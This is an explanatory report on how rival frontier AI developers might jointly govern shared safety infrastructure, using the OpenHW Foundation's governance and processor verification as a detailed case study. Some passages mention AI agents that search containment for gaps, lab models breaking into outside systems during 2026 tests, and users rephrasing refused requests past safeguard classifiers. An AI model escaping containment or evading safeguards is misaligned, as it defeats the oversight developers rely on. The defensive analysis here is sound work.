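# Governance models for shared, trusted infrastructure among AI developers

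## What could AI developers share, and what would make it trusted?

Shared infrastructure is code, hardware designs, test tools, data or rules that several companies use and maintain together. Competitors in many industries have it. Boeing and Airbus, for instance, collaborate on aviation safety information and standards. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an agenda written by AI scientists from several countries, cites this as a precedent for AI. The companies that train the most capable AI models face similar dangers and use similar equipment, so they could in principle build and check some of that equipment together. Governance models are different ways of settling who pays for the shared equipment, who may change it and who decides whether it works.

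A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the clearest cases, and most lists add Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Analysts at the California Assembly described frontier models as "the largest and most powerful" AI systems, but a statute needs a more precise definition. California's 2025 act, reproduced in the legal archive AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Any fixed number of operations will become outdated as computing gets cheaper, and the legislature told the state's Department of Technology to advise every year, starting by January 2027, on whether the definitions still fit.

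### Trusted and trustworthy

Security engineers can call a component trusted without praising it. *What Is Security Engineering?* (Anderson, 2020) adopts a definition from the US National Security Agency (NSA), in which a trusted component is one whose failure can break the security policy, while a trustworthy component is one that won't fail. Anderson's example is an NSA employee who sells secret keys to a Chinese diplomat without authorization. The employee is trusted, because the agency's secrets depended on him, but he is not trustworthy.

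The same goes for machinery. If a developer relies on one program to keep an AI system's computer off the internet, that program is trusted from the first day, even if nobody has ever tested it. Safety engineers have a parallel term, "critical component", which Anderson describes as one whose failure could lead to an accident when a hazard is present. For AI, a safety-critical component is one whose failure could by itself let an AI system cause serious harm. Most of the parts that developers might share are both trusted and safety-critical.

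Governments have tried to standardize how they check whether trusted computer systems are trustworthy. The blog post *Trusted vs trustworthy computer systems* (microkerneldude, 2008) traces these efforts from the American "Orange Book" of evaluation criteria to its replacement, the Common Criteria. In such an evaluation, according to Anderson, a security policy briefly states what the system must protect, and a security target details how a particular product will do so. Evaluators judge the product against its security target. A protection profile falls between these two documents and leaves out the details of any one device so that evaluators can compare products from different makers. Rivals could write a protection profile together without showing one another their designs.

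However, a certificate covers less than its holders tend to think. Anderson has come across many systems whose makers advertised them as secure because the hardware was, but which broke badly when a particular application ran on them or when people used them in ways the designers hadn't foreseen. A shared component would face this problem in each of the quite different companies that used it. Anderson also says a dependable system needs incentive as well as policy, mechanism and assurance, meaning that the people who maintain it must have a motive to do so properly. When a component belongs to everybody, that motive has to come from how the owners organise themselves.

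### Artefacts, evidence and rules

The most obvious thing to share is an artefact, meaning the part itself, such as source code, a circuit design or a trained model. Everyone who adopts an artefact runs the same thing, so a single repair or mistake reaches all of them. Engineers call a fault that affects every user of a shared part at once a common-cause failure.

Evidence is what people have found out about a part or a threat, such as test results, records of break-ins and lists of attack techniques. Companies can exchange it without changing their own systems, but it goes out of date. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda from the testing company Irregular, the research institute RAND and others, warns that a vulnerability found today may be irrelevant within months. Irregular discloses that it sells services of the kind the agenda recommends, and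 the agenda's rankings are only informed opinion, based on scores from 14 workshop participants and seven other experts. Some evidence takes the form of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) found that customers who build on a frontier model would benefit from a safety case for the model itself, and that developers do not currently make one available.

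Rules, including best-practice guides and formal standards, are probably the easiest thing to share, because a text about good practice needn't reveal how any one company works. That also means outsiders can't tell from the text whether a company follows it. Rules can still gain legal weight when a law refers to them. The act in AGORA requires large frontier developers to publish and comply with a framework that describes, among other things, how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices". So whoever writes those practices influences what companies must publicly account for.

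### Five candidate components

A hardware root of trust is a small block of circuitry that checks a machine's software before the software runs. When the machine powers up, the block computes a digital fingerprint of the first program and compares it with a value the owner has approved. The machine stops if the two differ; otherwise, that program checks the next one, and so on up to the operating system. The block can also sign the list of fingerprints and send it to someone elsewhere, who then knows what the machine is running without taking its operator's word. AI developers would use this mainly to guard model weights, the numbers that are adjusted in training and make up the model itself. Gekker and colleagues value them at billions of dollars in research and development.

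Containment software limits the files, networks and accounts that an AI agent can reach, and it keeps a log. An AI agent is a model that acts through tools such as a web browser or a command line. Most of the software's components are ordinary, such as virtual machines, firewalls and access permissions. The agent is the unusual part, because it may be a capable hacker and may look for gaps.

Evaluation tools are the questions, simulated settings and scoring programs that developers use to measure a model. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes one common type, the capture-the-flag exercise, in which evaluators tell the model that secret information sits on another machine in the network and let it use any method to break in. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains that other evaluations test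 for bad behaviour, such as lying or doing things nobody asked for, and that some examine the company's safety procedures instead of the model.

Safeguard classifiers are models that screen the inputs or outputs of another model for dangerous content. Anthropic runs them on its generally available models and leaves them off when measuring what a model can do without them. Screening is difficult because a user may start innocently and gradually change the context, or keep rephrasing a refused request. Kumari cites this pattern in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* as a reason why single-question tests fall short.

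The last candidate is a database of attacks and incidents, such as attempted thefts of weights, prompts that bypass a model's safeguards, containment faults and near misses. Gekker and colleagues argue that ordinary cybersecurity channels are not built to pass such reports between competing AI developers, so a failure one company discovers often stays unknown to the others until it happens again. California's act requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but it exempts the reports from public-records requests, and from 2027 the office will publish only an anonymised annual summary. That may be enough for legislators, but it won't help an engineer at a rival company who needs to fix the same flaw within a week.

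### Why rivals might share

Cost is the clearest reason to share. According to Kumari, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each set up in-house evaluations. Gekker and colleagues complain that without common standards every organisation assesses AI security for itself, which duplicates effort and leaves gaps. Costs rise steeply at the higher security levels. On RAND's scale, Gekker and colleagues expect a developer to need about a year to reach level 3, which stops moderately sophisticated attackers, and two to three years to reach level 4. Level 5, which should withstand states with billion-dollar budgets, would take at least five years and active government support. Much of the benefit of level 5 goes to the public rather than the company paying for it, so each company on its own will tend to spend too little. Pooling the cost helps, but it invites free riding, where a company uses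 the shared good without paying towards it.

Rival developers also share weak points. Antena 3's *Un mic startup israelian, în centrul incidentelor*, a Romanian report relaying CNBC, cites an industry executive who says that the big laboratories depend on a few specialist firms for data, capability tests and security tests. One of these firms, Irregular, has about 35 employees. Models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into outside systems during tests in 2026, and Irregular attributed all four cases to one issue, according to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026). In effect, the developers already shared a trusted component but had no joint arrangement for checking it.

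When a company grades its own model with its own test, others have reason to doubt the result, because the company has an obvious interest in it. Leading developers have promised the White House that they will work with an independent auditor or evaluator, and OpenAI has given four outside organisations access to models, source code and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But outside evaluators face what NPR calls a lopsided power dynamic, since they depend on the companies they assess. If several rivals and some outsiders maintained a test kit together, it would be harder for any one company to skew in its own favour, though this would not help if they all preferred an easy test. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make results mean much outside the specific settings of the test. Sharing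 a test would not solve that problem, and its blind spots would affect everyone who used it.

### Why they might not

Useful evidence tends to reveal sensitive details about the company that shares it. A good incident report shows which tools the company gives its agents, what its monitors watch and where they failed. California's act allows for this by letting developers redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish. Gekker and colleagues suggest anonymised reports, which work in a sector with hundreds of members, but with five or six frontier developers, the others could often guess who wrote a report.

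Competition also discourages sharing. The Singapore Consensus claims that "certain" safety advances bring little competitive edge, but better containment can bring one, because it lets a company's agents do more, sooner. In September 2026, OpenAI said it was working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). A day later, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) listed obstacles to a joint slowdown, including rivalry at home and abroad and the profit motive. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that the mere possibility of antitrust action may also deter companies from cooperating, even if the fear has little basis in law.

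The third objection is that sharing could help attackers. Thieves and saboteurs can read anything that members publish, and a private store shared by the whole industry is worth breaking into. For this reason, Gekker and colleagues want any sharing system treated as a high-value asset. Barrett and colleagues count attacks on the assurance system itself among the paths to harm.

### Who would run it

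In a member-governed body, paying members choose the committees, set the budget and decide the plans. One example is the OpenHW Foundation, whose members maintain a common repository of processor designs. In AI, some of the leading developers already coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum. Three other kinds of organisation do related work, and they differ mostly in who holds power and what happens to a company that ignores them.

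| Kind of body | Who decides | What it mainly produces | Hold over a company that ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member-governed body | The members who pay for it | Common code, designs, tools, data or guidance | It can end the company's membership |
| Standards body | Committees of experts, usually by consensus | Published specifications that anyone may follow | None, unless a law or a customer demands the standard |
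| Self-regulatory organisation | The industry, usually under a public regulator | Binding rules for its members | Discipline, such as fines or expulsion |
| Government agency | Officials, under a statute | Regulations, inspections, reports | Penalties under the law |

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a standards body. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal commission, is a self-regulatory organisation. In practice these categories overlap, since members of a repository also write rules for one another and a legislature can make a voluntary standard mandatory.

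### Four questions for any candidate

1. Does everyone need it? The developers must need the same thing, and not just things with the same name. Every one of them wants its machines to start with approved software only, and that need hardly varies. Containment varies more, because an agent that browses the web and an agent that edits internal code need different walls.

2. Can it be specified? A specification is good enough when two teams who never meet would agree on whether a given design passes. "Refuse to start any program without a valid signature" comes close. "Block dangerous answers" does not, although members could agree on an error rate over a fixed set of examples. Gekker and colleagues make a similar demand of standards, which in their view should name measurable properties, such as how fast a monitor detects an intrusion and how often it raises a false alarm, instead of asking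 companies to "adequately protect" something.

3. Does publishing it help attackers? Cryptographers have long assumed that the enemy knows everything about a system except the key, and the designer of a root of trust can work on the same assumption. A classifier has no key. Anyone with a copy can try one phrasing after another in private until something gets through. Evaluations spoil differently: once the questions are public they find their way into training data, and scores rise without any matching rise in ability.

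4. Does sharing it give away an advantage? Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes a line that American antitrust authorities drew for cybersecurity in 2014, with threat signatures and defensive measures on one side and prices, output, customers, costs and strategic plans on the other. Most attack data falls on the safe side. A classifier that a company trained on its own customers' conversations is a harder case, and so is containment good enough to bring a product out months earlier. A rough test is whether the sales staff would mention the part to a customer. If they would, the other members should expect to receive last year's version.

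## How does a member-governed repository work?

The OpenHW Foundation runs a shared repository, a common store of source files and their history with rules on who may change them. The files describe processor cores, the parts of a chip that carry out instructions. Companies that sell competing products can work on the same files, and anyone may copy the results. Engineers can specify a core in great detail, so members never have to agree on anything as vague as what counts as a dangerous answer. That makes cores easier to govern jointly than most AI components, so AI developers would probably need at least as much organisation as OpenHW has.

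### From OpenHW Group to OpenHW Foundation

The body began in 2019 as the OpenHW Group, a non-profit based in Ottawa. According to the FOSSi Foundation's *OpenHW Group Announced* (2019), it had 13 sponsors at launch, including Alibaba, the chipmakers NXP and Silicon Labs, and the French defence and electronics company Thales. They wanted high-quality cores for RISC-V, an open instruction set. An instruction set is the list of commands a processor must understand, and anyone may build a processor that follows an open one. The list doesn't include a processor design, so OpenHW's members set out to supply designs that companies could put into commercial chips.

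OpenHW's Duncan Bees wrote for the Eclipse Foundation (2022) that several of those designs came from ETH Zurich, the University of Bologna and Simon Fraser University, and that members then documented and tested them with the tools that commercial chip designers use. OpenHW went from one project in 2019 to more than twenty by the start of 2022.

The Eclipse Foundation, a non-profit association in Brussels that hosts open-source projects, had supplied OpenHW's development process and back office from the beginning. *OpenHW Group to Join the Eclipse Foundation, Expanding Open Source RISC-V Innovation* (Harris, 2024) announced that the group would join Eclipse outright. The new OpenHW Foundation is an Eclipse working group, a consortium of Eclipse members that relies on Eclipse for most of its governance. OpenHW already had its own organisation and more than 100 members and partners, but it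 chose to hand its administration to a host. The official reasons were stability and more time to work on its processor cores.

Published accounts differ on when the move happened. Harris expected the parties to complete it by December 2024, and Loungou (2025) wrote in *OpenHW Foundation Gains Momentum, Expands Membership* in August 2025 that OpenHW had joined "in December". The OpenHW Foundation's About page gives December 2025, but this is probably a mistake, because the new foundation's Steering Committee had already met in May 2025. December 2024 is the better date, although some of the legal work took longer. The Eclipse Foundation's board (2026) still had an update on the "OpenHW Group amalgamation" on its agenda in February 2026.

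### From proposal to release

A new design has to pass OpenHW's gate reviews, which cover planning and engineering, and Eclipse's reviews, which cover openness, staffing and legal ownership.

A gate is a point where a project must produce certain documents before it can continue. OpenHW Group's *programs* (2025), the repository for these documents, has a template for each of four gates: Project Concept, Project Launch, Plan Approve and Project Freeze. Judging by the names, members decide in turn whether an idea is worth pursuing, whether to start, whether the plan is good enough and whether the design is finished. Bees describes checklists that lead towards a design of industrial quality. Another template covers freezing the register-transfer level (RTL) code, which describes the circuit. After the freeze, everyone tests and builds the same version.

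In spring 2025, CEA, a French public research organisation, was at the first gate with its Project Concept for a core named CV64A60AX. The concept appeared on the agenda of OpenHW's *Technical Working Group* (2025), along with the results of recent ballots. The group was about to become the Technical Advisory Committee, and the handover left at least one question about ballots for new projects unresolved. That June, the Steering Committee of the OpenHW Foundation (2025) postponed that question until the new committee's first meeting.

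Under the Eclipse Foundation's Development Process, a project starts with a public proposal. The proposers refine it in the open and then go through a Creation Review, which gauges the members' response and checks that the project has enough people to make progress. The review also serves as the election of the first committers, who have the right to change the project's files. The proposers must submit short biographies explaining each candidate's connection to the incoming code, which in practice favours the donor's own engineers. An AI developer that donated its containment software under these rules would probably start out with most of the control over it, and its rivals would have to earn a share.

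Now suppose that an engineer at another company finds a fault in the core and writes a repair:

1. She signs a contributor agreement and a certificate of origin, in which she confirms that she has the right to hand over the code.
2. The project checks her code against its licence and its rules on intellectual property. Code that she copied from a proprietary design would fail here.
3. A committer reviews the repair and, if satisfied, adds it to the shared files.

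A contributor's employer doesn't need to be a member, since Eclipse's rules allow anyone to contribute, including direct competitors. The legal checks establish where the code came from and who vouches for it. They do little to show whether the code is safe, because a saboteur employed at a real company could sign the same forms.

If the engineer keeps contributing, a committer may nominate her as a committer too. The committers vote for at least a week, and she needs three votes in favour and none against. In a project with three committers or fewer, all of them must agree. The Project Management Committee, which oversees all of OpenHW's projects, must then approve her. No company can appoint a committer, and a parent project cannot force one on a project. Under the process, nobody has a right to the role "based on employment by an Eclipse member company". A committer who disrupts the project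 or is inactive for more than six months can lose the role if all the project leads agree.

The veto could cause trouble among a few large rivals, because a single committer from one company could block an engineer from another. The engineer could appeal, first to the project's leaders and eventually to Eclipse's board. These appeals are public, which should discourage petty vetoes.

Eclipse counts anything a project distributes beyond its committers as a release, except clearly labeled test builds. Before a release, the project lead must confirm that the team has followed the intellectual property rules, and the project must link the files it distributes to their source code. The team also prepares documents for a Release Review. Once the Project Management Committee approves them, Eclipse's staff publish them to all members for at least a week, then pass or fail the release. Any member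 may appeal to the board. A successful review covers further releases for a year, and small repairs need no new review, so an urgent fix doesn't have to wait a week.

### Who decides what

| Body | Who sits on it | What it decides | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering Committee | One person from each strategic member, plus elected participants | Strategy, roadmap, fees, yearly programme | Eclipse's Executive Director controls the budget |
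| Technical Advisory Committee | The same formula, plus a seat for the Project Management Committee and anyone the Executive Director adds | Rules on quality, supply-chain security and releases | The rules reach only projects that contribute to OpenHW-branded releases |
| Committers | Individuals whom their fellow committers elect | The code, and who else may change it | Eclipse's staff can step in |

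Members of the OpenHW Foundation choose its programme, and Eclipse Foundation staff draw up a budget to carry it out. Eclipse's *OpenHW Foundation Charter*, which the Steering Committee approved in June 2025, lets the committee set fees and approve the annual budget. However, the Eclipse Foundation's Working Group Process leaves financial plans "solely" to Eclipse's Executive Director, as Eclipse staff explained to the committee that September (OpenHW Foundation, 2025). In its slides, the Eclipse Foundation (2024) adds that committee members bear no fiduciary or operational responsibility, and presents this as a lighter burden for them. If member governance means that members set the budget, OpenHW is only partly member-governed.

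The Technical Advisory Committee also has less power than the OpenHW Foundation's About page suggests. The page credits the committee with "ensuring all projects meet rigorous industrial standards", but the Eclipse Foundation's Operations Guide gives a working group "no direct power" over ordinary open-source projects and recommends that participants gain influence by contributing. The committee's influence comes from the OpenHW brand. A project whose committers ignored the committee's quality rules could presumably still publish through Eclipse, but not as part of an OpenHW release.

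The committers therefore control the code from day to day, and they answer to Eclipse more than to the paying members. Eclipse's board approves the leaders of the Project Management Committee, which supervises the projects. The people involved overlap, however. When the OpenHW Foundation (2025) set up the Technical Advisory Committee in July, the reserved seat went to Mike Thompson, OpenHW's director of engineering. Jérôme Quévremont of Thales, who had chaired the old Technical Working Group, was due to stay on as chair.

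Eclipse's staff have emergency powers that would be important for a safety-critical component. If committers neglect their duties, for example by mishandling a vulnerability report, the staff can suspend access, add or remove committers, or close the project. They must publish their reasons and actions within a week. Until 2023 they could only close the project, which would have been a poor way to handle a vulnerability in software that people already relied on.

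### Which rules override the charter

The members can write their own charter, but Eclipse's rules prevail wherever the two conflict. Those rules include the bylaws, the membership agreement, the Development, Specification and Working Group Processes, and all other Eclipse policies, such as those on intellectual property and antitrust. When Thales suggested edits to the charter in June 2025, the minutes recorded that project licensing wasn't in it because Eclipse's Intellectual Property Policy already covered it.

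Eclipse can also change the overriding rules. In September 2025, Corbett's *Eclipse Foundation Working Group Process Amendments* told OpenHW's members about planned changes to the Working Group Process and invited them to two information sessions. Members could comment, but the decision was up to Eclipse's board, which had it on its October agenda (Eclipse Foundation, 2025). The same agenda included co-opting a board member from CEA List, a CEA institute. A large member may therefore have a say in the host's rules that smaller working group members lack.

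A host like this would appeal to rival AI developers because none of them could change the basic rules by winning over the others. They would instead have to trust the host and accept that its board may have other priorities. OpenHW is a small part of Eclipse's work. Eclipse had 304 members, 456 projects and 96 staff, according to Milinkovich in *A message from the Executive Director*.

### Seats, votes and fees

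OpenHW has strategic, participant and guest members. Each strategic member appoints one person to the Steering Committee and one to the Technical Advisory Committee. Participant members elect their representatives, and guests, which are typically universities and research centres, have no vote. On the Steering Committee, the participants get one seat, plus another for every five strategic seats beyond the first. With S strategic members, that gives:

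participant seats = 1 + (S − 1)/5, with the fraction rounded down

Most decisions need a simple majority of those present. Changes to the charter, the name or the members' fees need at least two thirds. If everyone attends, the numbers work out as follows:

| Strategic members | Participant seats | All seats | Votes needed for two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 6 | 2 | 8 | 6 |
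| 11 | 3 | 14 | 10 |

With three strategic members, they can change the charter and raise everyone's fees without the participants' votes. With eleven, they hold 11 of the 14 seats, about 79%, and can still do both if one of them votes no. As long as there are at least two strategic members, their share of the seats stays between two thirds and five sixths. The participants' votes matter only when the strategic members disagree with one another.

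The row with five is the most relevant to frontier developers. If five of them joined as strategic members, any four could change the charter or the fees even if the fifth and all the participants objected. A developer that expected to be outvoted would want a higher threshold, or a list of matters that require unanimity, before it joined.

The number of votes needed to amend the charter depends on attendance, because the threshold applies only to representatives present or represented by proxy, and half of the representatives make a quorum. If only three of the four were present or represented, two could in theory amend the charter. The members have been more cautious. At the launch meeting of the OpenHW Foundation (2025) in May, Thales, CEA and the participants' representative attended and one member was missing. Although they had a quorum, they postponed approval of the charter and put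 it to an electronic vote. Corbett (2025) reported in *Key Announcement* that the charter passed on 6 June and that Fabien Clermidy of CEA had agreed to chair the committee.

The participants' elected representatives have not been very varied. *OpenHW Foundation Working Group* (Fazli, 2026) announced that Bilal Zafar would represent the participants on the Steering Committee and Fatima Saleem on the Technical Advisory Committee. Both work for 10xEngineers, and both had represented the participants the year before.

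The Steering Committee must meet at least twice a year and the Technical Advisory Committee at least once a quarter. The Steering Committee planned to meet every two weeks at first but cancelled some meetings. Members must get 15 days' notice of a regular meeting, including a list of every action the committee might take, and the committee can't act on anything not listed. Steering Committee meetings are usually private, but the minutes are public. The notice period is too long for an emergency in a shared security component, so it helps that committers can fix code without a committee vote.

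Fees depend on a member's class and its annual revenue:

| Annual revenue or type of member | Strategic | Participant |
|---|---|---|
| Over €1 billion | €125,000 | €40,000 |
| Over €100 million, up to €1 billion | €90,000 | €25,000 |
| Over €50 million, up to €100 million | €60,000 | €10,000 |
| Over €10 million, up to €50 million | €40,000 | €10,000 |
| €1 million to €10 million | €20,000 | €5,000 |
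| Under €1 million | €20,000 | €1,500 |
| Government bodies, research organisations, NGOs | €25,000 | €6,000 |
| Academic and publishing organisations, user groups | €25,000 | €1,000 |

Guests pay nothing. Members also pay separate fees to the Eclipse Foundation. Its *OpenHW Foundation Working Group Participation Agreement* requires both strategic and participant members to hold at least a mid-level "Contributing" membership in the foundation.

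Strategic members are guaranteed seats on both committees. A company with more than €1 billion in revenue pays €85,000 a year more to be a strategic member than to be a participant. A research organisation gets the same seats and an equal vote for €20,000, a fifth of the large company's fee. This is generous to small members that can afford it, but a start-up with less than €1 million in revenue would pay over 13 times as much to be a strategic member as to be a participant.

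These fees are small by the standards of AI companies. Five frontier developers with revenues above €1 billion would pay a total of €625,000 a year as strategic members, roughly enough to employ a handful of engineers. OpenHW can operate on such fees because members also assign their own staff to the cores. Members of a body for AI safety components would need to do the same or pay far higher fees.

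### What a member gets for its money

OpenHW Foundation's *Transition FAQ* explains that organisations can use the designs without joining, and that membership lets them shape the roadmap and get the features they need. According to the foundation's membership page, members also get help from verification engineers, joint marketing and the right to put OpenHW logos on compliant products.

The Eclipse Foundation's *OpenHW Group Top Level Project Charter* allows three licences, and OpenHW mostly uses the Solderpad Hardware License, which adapts the Apache 2.0 software licence to hardware. This permissive licence lets anyone copy a design, change it and sell chips that contain it, without having to publish the changes.

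A member that loses a vote can copy everything and carry on alone or with others who agree, which limits what a majority can do to a minority. The departing member would lose the brand and the other members' future work, but keep the design. Rivals who distrust one another might find this more reassuring than any voting rule, since the worst outcome of joining is having the code but no partners.

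The weakness is that the foundation can't control the copies. The licence doesn't oblige a company to install a repair or disclose that it uses the design. If OpenHW found a serious fault in a core, it could publish a corrected version and withhold its logo from products with the old one, but it couldn't recall those products. Permissive licensing also encourages free riding, since a non-member gets the same files as a company that has paid €125,000.

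Some companies give away whole designs on these terms. Ainekko (2026), a start-up, announced in a June press release that OpenHW had accepted its CORE-ET platform, a design for chips that run AI models in devices such as robots and drones. The platform uses version 2.1 of the Solderpad licence, although the project charter mentions only the older versions 2.0 and 0.51. Ainekko says it wants a neutral place where others can improve the platform. This is the company's own account, but the motive makes sense because a small firm gains more from wide adoption than from secrecy. A frontier developer with a better containment system than its rivals might well conclude that it gains more from keeping the system secret.

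A shared repository can keep some of its contents private. In January 2026 the OpenHW Foundation (2026) launched a catalogue of European RISC-V designs from publicly funded research projects. Many are open, and OpenHW automatically copies its public GitHub repositories to a server in Europe so that the work doesn't depend on one host. Other entries remain private. AI developers could similarly publish descriptions of attack data or test questions while keeping the contents for members.

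### Activity and membership

According to Eclipse Foundation's activity statistics page, *OpenHW Foundation*, 99 people made 1,416 changes to the code in the year to April 2026, and 165 people submitted 651 reviews. One review can cover several changes, so the gap between these totals doesn't mean that half of the changes went unreviewed. The number of people who read the code is more encouraging. However, the changes were in only 14 repositories, while the OpenHW Foundation's GitHub page lists 63. That page also marks some cores as completed and one, the CV32E40X, as inactive. Anyone who relies on a shared component needs to know whether it is still being changed, completed or inactive, because a completed design may have nobody left to repair it.

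Membership is hard to measure. Harris counted more than 100 "members and partners" in 2024, while the current membership page gives "30+" organisations. The number fell partly because the older figure included partners and partly because, according to the OpenHW Foundation, its list leaves out members of the old group who are still moving across. OpenHW Foundation's *2026* (2026) lists nine new members, including Siemens and the German research organisation Fraunhofer. It also counts the Barcelona Supercomputing Center as new, although Harris had named it as part of the old group in 2024, so some of the growth comes from old members transferring.

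OpenHW has kept members from rival economies. Its charter supports the goal of the EU Chips Act, which aims to strengthen the European Union's semiconductor industry, yet the Beijing Institute of Open Source Chip joined in 2025. The non-profit lowRISC, which also joined recently, is more relevant to AI developers. The OpenHW Foundation welcomed it as a participant member and praised its work on OpenTitan, an open-source root of trust.

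## How do members verify a shared component?

OpenHW's voting and review rules settle who may change a processor design, but an approved design can still compute wrong answers. Members look for such faults through industrial verification, checking the design against its specification with the plans, tools and completion criteria that companies use for commercial products. They do this before anyone manufactures the chip because faults are hard to repair afterwards. According to *VSpector* (Jia, You and colleagues, 2026), a company can usually deal with a fault in a finished processor only by disabling the affected feature, which often makes the chip much slower.

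The CV32E40P, OpenHW's first finished core, went through the whole process. It is a small 32-bit processor for low-power devices such as industrial controllers and consumer electronics. According to the Eclipse Foundation, the PULP Platform research team maintained it as RI5CY until contributing it to OpenHW in February 2020. Verification began on 27 February 2020, the day OpenHW's shared test environment, CORE-V-VERIF, went live. CORE-V-VERIF is a repository of tests, test software and plans for several OpenHW cores, which are kept in separate repositories. By the time the members froze the design that December, they had found and resolved 47 issues in it and 38 in the user manual, according to OpenHW Group's *Verification*.

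### From plan to freeze

Engineers test a processor mainly by running programs on it. Because the number of possible programs is infinite, they need a verification plan that sets out what to test and when to stop. *Planning for RISC-V Success*, by Graham, Sutton and colleagues, shows part of the plan for the second version of a processor core. One goal is to test an instruction that sets a loop's starting address with every register that could supply its input. The team runs random tests, checks each result against a reference model, and uses a counter to record which registers the tests have used.

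Engineers write some of the test programs by hand. Each of these directed tests targets a particular feature and checks its own answer. A random instruction generator produces the rest, which are valid programs with instruction sequences that a person would be unlikely to think of. OpenHW extended Google's open-source generator, riscv-dv, to test interrupts and debugging more thoroughly, and left Google's code unchanged so that it could keep taking updates.

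Nobody knows the right answer to a random program in advance. The team gets it from the reference model, a separate implementation of the specification, in this case a software simulator. A testbench, the software that surrounds the design during simulation, runs the same program on the core and on the model. OpenHW Group's *CV32E4 Simulation Testbench and Environment* describes the method, known as step-and-compare:

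1. The simulated core finishes one instruction.
2. The testbench makes the reference model execute one instruction and stop.
3. The testbench compares the program's current position, the 32 general registers and the control registers.
4. If anything differs, the testbench reports an error. Otherwise the core moves on to the next instruction.

An engineer can then see the first instruction that went wrong, instead of a strange result thousands of instructions later. A test also fails if no comparison takes place. Engineers can leave a control register out of the comparison, as they do with a time register that exists in the model but not in the core. Interrupts are harder to compare, because a model running by itself cannot predict when an outside signal will reach the core. In version 1, the testbench had to compensate for these timing differences, an approach OpenHW calls successful but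 inefficient. In version 2, the testbench passes the outside events to the model.

Code coverage records which parts of the design the tests exercised, and functional coverage records which of the planned situations occurred. When the tests miss something, the team can write another test, prove that no program could reach it, or waive the gap and give a reason. During work on version 2, engineers suspected that three combinations of conditions in the core's controller could never occur, and a formal tool proved them right. Removing these combinations would have meant repeating long formal runs and updating the waiver files. It was too late for that, according to an entry in the Eclipse Foundation (2025) archive, so the team waived the gaps. The proof makes this waiver harmless, but the decision shows that the schedule can influence which gaps are waived.

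Functional coverage also takes a lot of code. Graham and colleagues estimate 10 to 30 lines per instruction, or about 9,000 lines for the 300 instructions that version 2 added. They generated the code from a machine-readable specification because writing it by hand is tedious and error-prone.

In formal verification, an engineer writes an assertion, a precise statement about how the design must behave, and a tool tries to prove that it holds for every possible sequence of inputs. Sometimes the tool can prove it for only a limited number of clock cycles. For version 2, OpenHW generated 198 assertions from instruction descriptions written in Sail, a language for specifying instruction sets. The tool also deliberately introduced faults into the design to check that an assertion then failed. OpenHW ran the proofs on seven configurations of the core during development but fully proved only two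 of them on the final version.

After completing the plan, the team works through a checklist and freezes the design. In *Updates for Functional RTL Freeze*, OpenHW's Mike Thompson turned his colleagues' comments into a general checklist template and a version for this core. The notes on such a checklist matter as well as the ticks. In OpenTitan's *Ibex Processor Core Checklist*, which covers a different processor, one review item is marked done although minor to-dos remain.

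Under OpenHW Group's *Core Versions and RTL Freeze Rules*, engineers may change a frozen configuration only in ways that leave its behaviour identical. An automatic check compares each proposed change with the frozen version. A repair changes the behaviour by definition, so it goes into a new version with its own implementation number, and OpenHW must document and freeze that version too. Software can read the number from the chip, so a customer could check which version a product contains.

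### What each method found

OpenHW classified the issues by how the team found them. The figures below leave out errors in the manual.

| Method | Version 1, frozen December 2020 | Version 2, frozen June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 18 | 20 |
| Formal verification | 13 | 18 |
| People reading the code | 13 | 4, including automatic style checks |
| Automatic style checks | 2 | In the row above |
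| Unknown | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 47 | 42 |

Only 40 of the 47 issues in version 1 were functional faults. Four concerned coding style, one was in a logging tool outside the core, one nobody could reproduce, and one was invalid.

Simulation looks like the strongest method in version 1 largely because of directed tests, which account for 10 of its 18 finds. The design team had supplied many of those tests. OpenHW credits step-and-compare with six finds and random programs with only two. The random generator may have been more useful than this suggests. The categories overlap, because a random program reveals a fault only when someone compares its results with the correct ones. The simpler tests probably also ran first and found the easy faults.

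Reading the code found as many issues as formal verification, without needing a licence for an expensive tool. *TheHuzz* (Kande, Crump and colleagues, 2022) cites similar evidence from a hardware security competition with 54 teams, in which manual inspection combined with simulation found 61% of the bugs and a leading formal tool found 48%.

Formal tools are better than random simulation at finding faults that arise only under rare combinations of conditions. Steve Richmond of Silicon Labs, who helped lead the verification group, said the formal tool found faults that required an unusual mix of instructions, memory delays and register settings, and that random simulation would have needed a large investment to reach them. His remarks appear on RISC-V International's site, in an article by the tool's vendor, OneSpin, which had an obvious interest in quoting him.

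In version 2, the formal work also turned up 12 errors in the manual, mostly descriptions of instructions that readers could misinterpret. An engineer has to decide what a vague sentence means before turning it into an assertion. Finding these errors is especially useful for a shared component, since adopters at other companies rely on the manual and may never speak to the designers.

Teams rerun old tests after every repair because a fix can introduce a new bug. In version 2, for example, simulation caught a deadlock that could leave the core stuck. A fix to the floating-point instructions, which handle numbers with fractions, had created it.

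### Who did the work

OpenHW's members contributed engineers, tools and computing time. Richmond, Thompson and Moore, who worked for Silicon Labs, OpenHW and the simulation company Imperas, name most of the people involved.

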